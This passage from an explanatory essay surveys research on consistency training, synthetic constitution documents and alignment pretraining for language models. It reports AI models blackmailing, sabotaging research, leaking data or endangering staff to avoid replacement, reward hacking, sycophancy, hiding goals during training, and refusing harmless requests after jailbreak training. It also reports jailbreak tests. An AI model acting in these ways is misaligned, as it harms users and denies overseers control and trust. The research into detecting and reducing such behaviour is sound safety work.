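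For a language model, the equivalent of more unusual forks is a wider range of serious decisions. The essay's examples include a user who argues that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster, and a chance to influence people so that the world runs in ways most of them would like better. A generator would then vary each scenario's setting, details and length. If every training scenario about escaping control were an obvious test, "refuse" and "refuse during tests" would fit the data equally well. Varied settings could help distinguish these two rules.

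The essay cites a 2016 experiment in which varying the walls, lighting and furniture in a simulator helped a drone fly in the real world. It also notes that little work has tested this approach on alignment directly.

The proposal assumes that the developer already knows which features are irrelevant. It could also backfire. Suppose a developer trains a model to seek power ruthlessly and reason well, then adds examples in which it concludes that it is only a helpful assistant. According to the essay, a strong reasoner would notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. The conclusion in the added examples would still be false even if the developer varied their settings.

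### Behavior that nobody can safely test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the central difficulty in controlling an advanced AI's motivations as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers must train and test the system on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well when it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. They can't test that case directly, because creating such an opportunity would risk the catastrophe. The problem also grows with capability, since a system that is better at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations.

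An exact invariant seems ideal because testing Wang's equivariant networks at one orientation covered all the others. If a model treated dangerous inputs exactly like safe ones, developers could likewise test it on the safe ones and rely on the result for the dangerous ones.

The analogy is imperfect because rotating an object leaves everything relevant unchanged, while giving a model real power changes what its actions can achieve. A model that behaves well only because misconduct would fail has a reason to behave differently once it has real power. Developers can make this difference irrelevant only through training, and they cannot check how the model behaves in the dangerous case, where its power is real.

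Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend would not kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance. Also, a model needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. Developers can test it on huge numbers of safe inputs and see how its behavior changes under different kinds of training. If they could establish that it was not faking good behavior, they could safely study changes similar to the shift from safe to dangerous inputs. If an invariant held through many such changes, that would be good evidence that it would hold through one more, but weaker evidence if the model could recognize all the earlier ones as tests.

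### From consistent answers to good ones

The last premise faces the objection raised in the flood-damage example, where transitivity allows both the honest order and its reverse. A model could also ignore irrelevant features and act consistently with its judgments while being dishonest. For example, it could recommend lying to every customer, regardless of the customer's name, and then lie as it recommended.

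A developer can combine invariants with a few answers known to be right. Ten options, for example, form 45 pairs. If the developer labels the nine pairs that are adjacent in the correct ranking, transitivity determines the order of the other 36. The values come from the developer's labels, and the invariant extends them to unlabeled cases.

In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues also took the values from outside the model. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on US census data, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to match the assembly's votes. Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The test questions were new pairings from the same set of 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the result shows generalization to new comparisons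 more than to new subjects. The training targets were vote shares, which need not be transitive, as the park, library and clinic example shows.

Combining answers with invariants also spreads mistakes. Suppose the developer supplies nine comparisons for the ten options, but one of them wrongly places the worst option above the best. If the other eight correctly rank the remaining nine options, transitivity puts the worst option above all of them. That one mistake makes nine of the 45 pairwise preferences wrong, even though the preferences are still coherent.

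## Training a language model to answer consistently

Suppose a user asks a language model whether 51 is prime. The correct answer is no, since 51 = 3 × 17. If the user adds "I'm pretty sure it is", the answer should stay the same, but a sycophantic model, which tends to agree with users even when they are wrong, may change it. Consistency training uses the model's answer to the original question as the training target for the version that includes the user's opinion. Nobody has to know the correct answer, so developers can produce such data with little effort on almost any subject. The drawback is that the model also learns to repeat its own mistakes.

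### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It has four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, without the feature that should not matter.
2. Record the model's response to it.
3. Add the feature to make an altered prompt.
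4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

The last step minimizes

loss = −log p(y | altered prompt)

where y is the recorded response. Abu-Mostafa's hints also penalize a difference between two outputs, but they let both outputs move. In BCT the recorded response is fixed, so training pulls the altered prompt's response toward the clean one's.

Chua and colleagues wanted to improve chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, a model often writes a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the hint. The group trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples, most of them multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. The group chose the suggestions at random, so some were correct. If all the suggestions had been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever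 the user suggested. The group also added 10,000 ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

The tests used new sets of questions and nine kinds of pressure, eight of which were absent from training. Most rows of the table show how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. The rows for "Are you sure?" and swapped responses show how often the model changed its answer. The control model trained on its own responses to clean prompts.

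| Pressure | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt adds an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black squares mark correct answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
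| Model must explain a wrong answer attributed to it | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Good bets win in the examples, but not in the test question | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two responses to be compared swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |

On average, BCT reduced the effect of the eight untrained pressures by 37%, compared with 12% for the control. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as in the control.

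Varying the wording of the training data improved generalization. When the group expressed the user's suggestion in 64 slightly different ways, the average reduction for untrained pressures was 37%, compared with 20% when they used only one wording. This supports the previous section's argument for varying the irrelevant details of training scenarios.

BCT did not make the model consistent in general. Swapping the order of the two responses affected it almost as much as before. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no misleading text to ignore. BCT also cannot train directly against this bias, because the responses must appear in some order, so no prompt is clean. When the researchers paraphrased a question, the trained model's answers varied as much as the control's. The model seems to have learned to ignore hints about the answer, which is a narrower rule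 than responding the same way to all equivalent prompts.

### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT on newer Google models and introduced a second method, activation consistency training (ACT). Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each piece of text. ACT trains the model to process an altered prompt as it originally processed the clean one:

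loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h denotes the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ those of the model before training. The average covers all layers, but only the text at the end that both prompts share, because matching every position made the model behave erratically.

Before training, the group tested the idea on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by copying activations from clean prompts into the model as it processed altered prompts. With the copied activations, the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT is meant to build this effect into the model's weights, and it raised the figure from 49% to 64%.

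The researchers compared both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on responses from an older model and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. For DPO, they used the response to the clean prompt as the preferred response and the response to the altered prompt as the rejected one. In the sycophancy results below, "resisted" is the percentage of cases in which the model did not choose the wrong answer suggested by the user, and "accuracy" is its percentage score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, without suggestions.

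| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resisted | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resisted | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Older model's responses | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| ACT | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| BCT | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |

The older responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 24 points. BCT avoids this problem because the model generates its own targets. If the developer changes the rules for good responses, new targets will reflect the change once the model follows the new rules.

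The group also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, for example by presenting them as part of a role-play. These are the percentages of requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, with one column for each test set.

| Training | Harmful (ClearHarm) | Harmful (WildguardTest) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
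| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Older model's responses | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in ClearHarm, but the model also refused more harmless requests. These requests were chosen to look harmful, so such refusals would be rarer in ordinary use. The training data probably contributed to the extra refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the jailbreak, so every target was a refusal. A model could fit this data equally well by responding as it would to the clean prompt or by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. They expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

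These experiments provide limited evidence about unfamiliar kinds of pressure. The sycophancy test used new questions but the same kind of suggestion as in training. The jailbreak test mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks without reporting them separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers other problems, including expressions of frustration and prompts whose examples push a model into a harmful persona. The researchers found that training against one problem sometimes reduced another as well. BCT worked well against the persona prompts, but methods that match internal activity either failed or also suppressed harmless behavior.

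### Influence that the model stops mentioning

BCT trains a model to copy its whole response to a clean prompt. That response never mentions a user's suggestion, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. As a side effect, the model is trained not to mention the suggestion even if it still affects the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models do learn to hide this influence, which makes it harder to detect by reading their reasoning.

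Their alternative compares only how often a chosen behavior occurs. Suppose a model picks option B in 20% of its responses to a clean prompt and in 70% when the user suggests B. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that bring the 70% closer to 20%, and the reasoning can still mention the suggestion. This training reduced the suggestion's influence about as much as BCT did, and the models mentioned the suggestion almost as often as before.

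### Repairing preference data

Developers can also enforce consistency in the data before training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, did this for preference data using three rules: choices should be transitive, they should not depend on the order of the options, and asking which option is worse should give the opposite answer to asking which is better.

Their method, REPAIR, turns inconsistent comparisons into a ranking. Each item's score is

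(wins − losses)/comparisons

Suppose people compare four summaries and prefer A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. The first three choices form a cycle. A has two wins and one loss, so its score is 1/3. B and C both score 0, and D scores −1. The ranking is therefore A first, B and C tied, and D last. REPAIR writes out every comparison that this ranking implies: A over B, C and D, and B and C over D. This reverses the choice of C over A, drops the comparison between B and C, and adds B over D and C over D.

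Liu and colleagues started with 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of them at random to simulate mistakes. REPAIR produced 30,900 consistent comparisons from these, and twice as many when it also included questions about which summary was worse. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on each version of the data. The table shows percentages.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice in either order | Opposite choice for "worse" |
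|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Comparisons with 10% flipped | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired, plus "worse" questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

The repaired data made the model more consistent but did not make it agree with people more often. The model became more consistent on questions about "worse" only when the training data included such questions, so it did not infer that rule from transitivity and order consistency. With equal amounts of repaired and unrepaired data, the gains in transitivity and order consistency remained, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%.

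In a separate experiment, the group trained models to judge search results and used them in a sorting program that relies on transitivity to skip comparisons. Training on repaired data raised the correlation between the program's rankings and the reference rankings from 0.58 to 0.61. For the model trained on unrepaired data, asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers raised the correlation only to 0.60 and took twice as many model calls. GPT-3.5 produced the reference rankings, so this result does not show closer agreement with people.

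Random mistakes are also the easiest to repair, because they tend to contradict other comparisons. But if every annotator preferred longer summaries, the comparisons could be transitive, and REPAIR would preserve that bias.

Preference data can also be made consistent across goals. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used reward models, which score responses, to build preference pairs in which helpfulness and harmlessness do not conflict. Training on these pairs improved both by an average of 23% compared with the original data. The model therefore improved in more than consistency, but the judgments about what is helpful and harmless came from the reward models.

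### Copying good and bad behavior

Consistency training on a model's own responses has no such outside source of values. Suppose two models each behave well on 60% of altered prompts, but one behaves well on 90% of clean prompts and the other on only 30%. The second might do better on altered prompts if, for example, they mention that someone will check the answer. Perfect consistency training has these effects:

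| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good behavior on clean prompts | 90% | 30% |
| Good behavior on altered prompts, before training | 60% | 60% |
| Good behavior on altered prompts, after training | 90% | 30% |

Both models are now perfectly consistent, so a developer can predict each one's behavior on altered prompts from its behavior on clean ones. But training made model B worse. As with Wang's equivariant networks, error can be equal across inputs and still be high.

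Removing bad targets can prevent this. Irpan and colleagues used only prompts on which the model already behaved well. But a person or program has to recognize the bad responses, and a filter that misses some of them leaves a larger share of bad targets for a model that behaves badly more often. Suppose a filter keeps every good response and misses 10% of the bad ones. For every 100 clean prompts, model A has 90 good targets and 1 bad one, so 99% of its targets are good. Model B has 30 good targets and 7 bad ones, so only 81% are good.

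Some methods do more than copy the original rate. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a common approach in which a model generates several responses, a filter keeps those that satisfy a consistency rule, and the model trains on them. Suppose the rule is to keep the majority answer among three attempts. If each attempt is good with probability p, the majority is good with probability

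p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 this is 97%, but for p = 0.3 it is 22%. If training reproduces these rates exactly and the developer repeats the process, they become 99.8% and 12%, so the more common behavior becomes even more common.

### Experiments on models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether this happens in practice. They first fine-tuned open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, producing 108 models with four kinds of fault:

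- Reward hacking: the model cheats to get a high score on a task.
- Emergent misalignment: training on risky financial advice makes the model's behavior harmful more generally.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".

The researchers then trained each faulty model on targets it had generated from new prompts. They tested seven methods: BCT, ACT, and five others that fine-tuned the model on its own responses, for example by choosing the response it was most confident in or by having it revise a draft. The table shows how often the fault became less common across all seven methods, and the average percentage-point change in its rate with ACT and BCT.

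| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT and BCT made Africa and Mani's models more sycophantic, the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues had found. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This may be only part of the explanation, because the clean prompt in their paper's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with.

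The large reductions in cheating with ACT and BCT also call for caution, because they may partly reflect a general loss of ability. The paper reports average MMLU scores of 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Random guessing would score 25%. These figures do not fit well with the paper's averages for individual models, so the size of the loss is unclear.

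For methods that choose the highest-scoring of several responses, Africa and Mani prove a simple condition. The choice makes a fault more common if responses with higher scores are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are sycophantic and the method picks the best of three. If every sycophantic response scores higher than every honest one, the chosen response is sycophantic with probability

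1 − 0.6³ = 78%

If every sycophantic response scores lower, the probability is 0.4³, or about 6%. But in most of the experiments, scores had little relation to the faults, so this mechanism cannot explain most of the changes.

For comparison, the researchers trained some models on a single response to each prompt, with no scoring or revision. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own responses to new prompts. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average. Four of the five methods that add selection or revision increased it by 4.2 to 7.8 points, although in direct comparisons only one of those differences was statistically significant.

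Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary between responses and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. A fault's stability may depend on the model's size. In models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points over ten runs and fell in none of them, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten.

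The most promising remedy is to correct stable faults before consistency training. The five self-training methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without instruction tuning, but the average change was −0.2 points in the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Africa and Mani also recommend retesting models after consistency training, at the size the developer will use. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

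### When the source of the targets is misaligned

An open question in AISI's *Learning Theory* research agenda is whether consistency training still works when the model is adversarial to human values. Africa and Mani, who work at AISI, partly answer this with their finding that even a model with emergent misalignment can improve by training on its own responses, but a sycophantic model usually gets worse.

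A developer might avoid the problem by taking the targets from a more trustworthy model. Africa and Mani tried this to reduce reward hacking in one 8-billion-parameter model. When they replaced half of its targets with responses from a Llama model of the same size that had not had the harmful training, the reduction in cheating rose from 19.5% to 39.0%. When they used responses from a 70-billion-parameter model for half of the targets, the reduction fell from 24.9% to 2.4%. This suggests that a trustworthy source may not be enough, though the researchers do not know why the stronger model's responses worked less well.

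None of these experiments involved a model that deliberately hides its goals. Such a model could behave well throughout training and differently in use, so even a perfect filter would find no bad targets to remove. Africa and Mani expect this kind of scheming to be stable and goal-directed, and they say consistency training tends to strengthen faults of that kind.

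## Synthetic documents that explain the reasons for conduct

Consistency training spreads whatever values a model already has, and it can entrench bad ones. A developer who wants to choose the values can instead write a set of principles, often called a constitution or model spec, and have a language model generate training documents consistent with them. The documents may be conversations, news articles, forum threads or short stories. The invariant is that every example of conduct fits the same principles, and many of the documents also explain the reasons for the conduct. For instance, if the principles require an AI to accept being shut down, a story about a hospital's scheduling system and a chat with a bank's assistant should both be consistent with that requirement.

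### How developers write and check the documents

Since no simple program can decide whether a story fits a principle, language models do most of the checking as well as the writing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic produced conversations in which its model Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
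3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Generate a reply, with temporary instructions that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the conversation with the relevant section and rewrite the reply to fit it as closely as possible.

The group tested the results with honeypots, simulated tasks in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests before this training and in about 1% after it. Without step 6, the rate after training was 19%. The replies from step 5 already roughly followed the constitution, so a loosely enforced constraint had very little effect here.

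Constraining only the actions also had little effect. The group generated about 10,000 transcripts of Claude in honeypots similar to the tests, and a judge model kept only those in which Claude resisted. Training on them reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. The group then generated transcripts with temporary instructions that led Claude to discuss its ethical reasons, and again kept only those with good conduct. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. Since Claude resisted in both sets of transcripts, the reasons probably caused the larger reduction.

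A check by a model is only as reliable as the model's judgment. Kutasov and colleagues got even worse results when they selected transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic was then using to score responses than when they used the judge model. They think the preference model could not reliably recognize good conduct in these situations.

Checking examples one at a time can also miss faults in the dataset as a whole. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question is vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team now has a language model scan batches of examples for recurring patterns and count how often each occurs. Such patterns carry over to the trained model. When the team removed examples that opened by validating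 the user's emotions, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%.

### Identical examples, different values

Examples of good conduct can fit several values, which is the underspecification problem again. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations can determine which value a model learns. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons for it. Fine-tuning then uses conversations that demonstrate the conduct.

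Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant states its preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, value American things, or simply like those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by attachment to America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

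The copies learned different values. The first preferred affordable items in subjects the training did not cover, such as art, transportation and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

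This is predictable generalization as defined at the start, at least in direction. Someone who had read the two specs could have predicted which way each model would lean on a new subject. They could not have predicted from the specs how strong the preference would be, or what a model would do when affordability conflicts with something else, such as safety. The prediction is also easier than most that developers need, because each spec centered on one simple value and the test questions raised that value directly.

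### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, the agentic misalignment tests. In these tests, a model managing a company's email reads that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explains why fear of termination distorts judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

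The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or email. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each model misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. With 41 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to match the results of fine-tuning alone. The researchers varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. At the upper end, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved, with or without the documents, if the conversations included written reasoning. This test therefore cannot show whether the documents still help a model that has had a lot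 of training in reasoning. These comparisons also used only one seed.

To test what a spec should contain, the researchers then wrote three versions with the same five core rules: one with the rules alone, one with explanations of the values behind them, and one of equal length with many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment. Both also made models less likely to reinterpret their safety rules as a justification for harm, as the percentages in this table show.

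| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20 | 6 |
| Rules and subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules and explanations | 2 | 0 |

The email tests differ from the training conversations more in format than in subject, because the spec discusses self-preservation at length. The tests also cover only a few kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures of frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

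The Google DeepMind team tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash. Midtraining on documents improved results on most of the team's safety tests, often adding to the improvement from fine-tuning. The team spent weeks without positive results, and several early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could also name the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation, which resembles the gap between judgment and action in Mythos 5. Testing only what the model knew about its principles would have wrongly suggested that the training had worked.

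### Documents about how AIs behave

A model might also learn how to behave from what people write about AI in general. Pretraining text includes much fiction and commentary about dangerous AIs, and a model that has learned to expect dangerous behavior from an AI may behave that way when playing the role of one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens.

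The group wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 of them, taken from articles about AI safety, it generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The AI always chose the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. Each document also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The group generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data for two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

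| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. Documents about aligned AIs made that preference strong, even on questions without matching documents. But the textbook questions have the same two-choice format and cover similar dangers, so they are fairly close to the training data.

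After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the aligned documents only during the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs was less aligned than the ordinary model before post-training but better aligned after it.

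OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

| Tests | Result after reasoning training |
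|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' questions | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst, with smaller differences on the textbook questions |
| Conversations | Both kinds of document usually gave similar scores, equal to or better than no documents |
| Tasks for agents, such as impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

The effect therefore faded as the tests became less like the documents. On one conversation benchmark that measures concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents even did better than the copy trained on aligned ones. The OpenAI researchers suggest that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behavior from later training. If so, a developer cannot predict a finished model's conduct just by checking whether the AIs in its training documents behave well.

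The two studies differ in ways that could explain the weaker result. OpenAI trained its model on about 340 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion for Tice and colleagues' models, and did so only after pretraining. OpenAI also gave the model no examples of good conduct afterward, and Li and colleagues found that documents alone had much less effect than documents followed by examples.

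Later training doesn't always remove the effect. In an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues on a smaller Claude model, the advantage from constitution documents and high-quality conversations lasted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in other subjects. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. They think that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining wherever its safety training gives too little guidance. On this view, the documents act as a prior, like a simulator's assumptions.

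### Reflections throughout pretraining

If early expectations matter this much, introducing the principles at the start of training might help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. A language model read a constitution and the first part of each document, then wrote a first-person comment that discussed the text and cited relevant articles of the constitution. The researchers reviewed samples by hand to choose the generating model and improve its instructions. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and a special marker before each one signaled that the assistant was speaking.

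The group pretrained five models with 3 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens:

- one on ordinary documents;
- one with harmful documents filtered out;
- one with reflections from the beginning;
- one with reflections only in midtraining;
- one with reflections in both stages.

All five models then received the same fine-tuning. Training with reflections from the beginning used exactly the same tokens as training with them only in midtraining, so comparing the two isolates the effect of timing. One test used moral dilemmas unlike those in the training data. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. The table shows the percentage-point advantage of including reflections from the beginning rather than only in midtraining, for the main experiment and a smaller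 one.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky choice in moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The larger model with reflections only in midtraining did no better on the dilemmas than the one trained on ordinary documents. However, adding reflections only in midtraining protected against jailbreaks at least as well as including them from the start of training. The best time to add reflections may therefore depend on whether a developer wants a model to refuse certain requests or to apply principles to new situations.

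In another experiment, the group removed every fine-tuning example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model trained with reflections from the beginning still cited those articles 21% as often as it did with the full fine-tuning data, while the ordinary model never cited them. Some principles had therefore carried over from pretraining to the assistant's replies without fine-tuning examples that cited them.

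The carryover depended on fine-tuning data in the same style as the reflections. The benefit on moral dilemmas shrank when the models were fine-tuned on the source datasets' original answers instead. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened all the models' values and made jailbreaks much more effective, though the models trained on reflections early still had stronger values than the others. Mixing in 5% safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

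In the smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues also tried third-person reflections and neutral summaries. Both gave scores on the constitution questions close to those of the ordinary model, so extra text about the documents was not enough by itself. These models are far smaller than commercial ones. Because they often hedged or refused when answering dilemmas freely, the group measured which option each model assigned a higher probability, which does not show how the model would act as an agent.

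### When a narrow fault spreads

Bad conduct can also generalize from a narrow set of examples, as in the emergent misalignment that Africa and Mani studied. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. When they instead fine-tuned on the same code with requests that presented it as material for a security course, most of the broader misbehavior disappeared, so the reason for writing the code affected how the behavior generalized. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two datasets contain almost the same text but imply different intentions. A helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but would not slip it into an unsuspecting user's program.

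A natural remedy is to mix examples of good conduct into the risky data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Selective Generalization* (2025) by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on every other subject. They used this setup as a stand-in for cases where a developer wants to teach a skill without side effects. Adding about 300 examples of helpful and harmless replies to the training data did not prevent the misbehavior from spreading. Giving those examples much more weight helped, but the model then learned less of what the medical data taught.

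Azarbal and colleagues got a better balance by penalizing changes from the original model:

loss = loss on the new data + β D

Here D measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on the good examples have moved from the original model's, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty constrains the probabilities of all possible next words, whereas an ordinary training example supplies only one correct reply. A trade-off remained between learning the new material and staying aligned.

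The group's other experiment shows that a model can learn a fault from a dataset with no errors. The group fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B, on greatest common divisor problems. In some of them, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also started agreeing with users' wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. "Confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" fit this dataset equally well. Chua and colleagues avoided a similar ambiguity by choosing the users' suggestions at random. Azarbal and colleagues tried adding examples in which the assistant corrects mistakes, but only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject.

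Azarbal and colleagues deliberately used few good examples, which did not cover the situations where the misbehavior appeared, so these results are consistent with the successes of Li and Kutasov and their colleagues. But a developer who adds good examples should be careful about declaring success. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting bad data or training on harmless data afterward hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad training data.

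### Why the fault spreads

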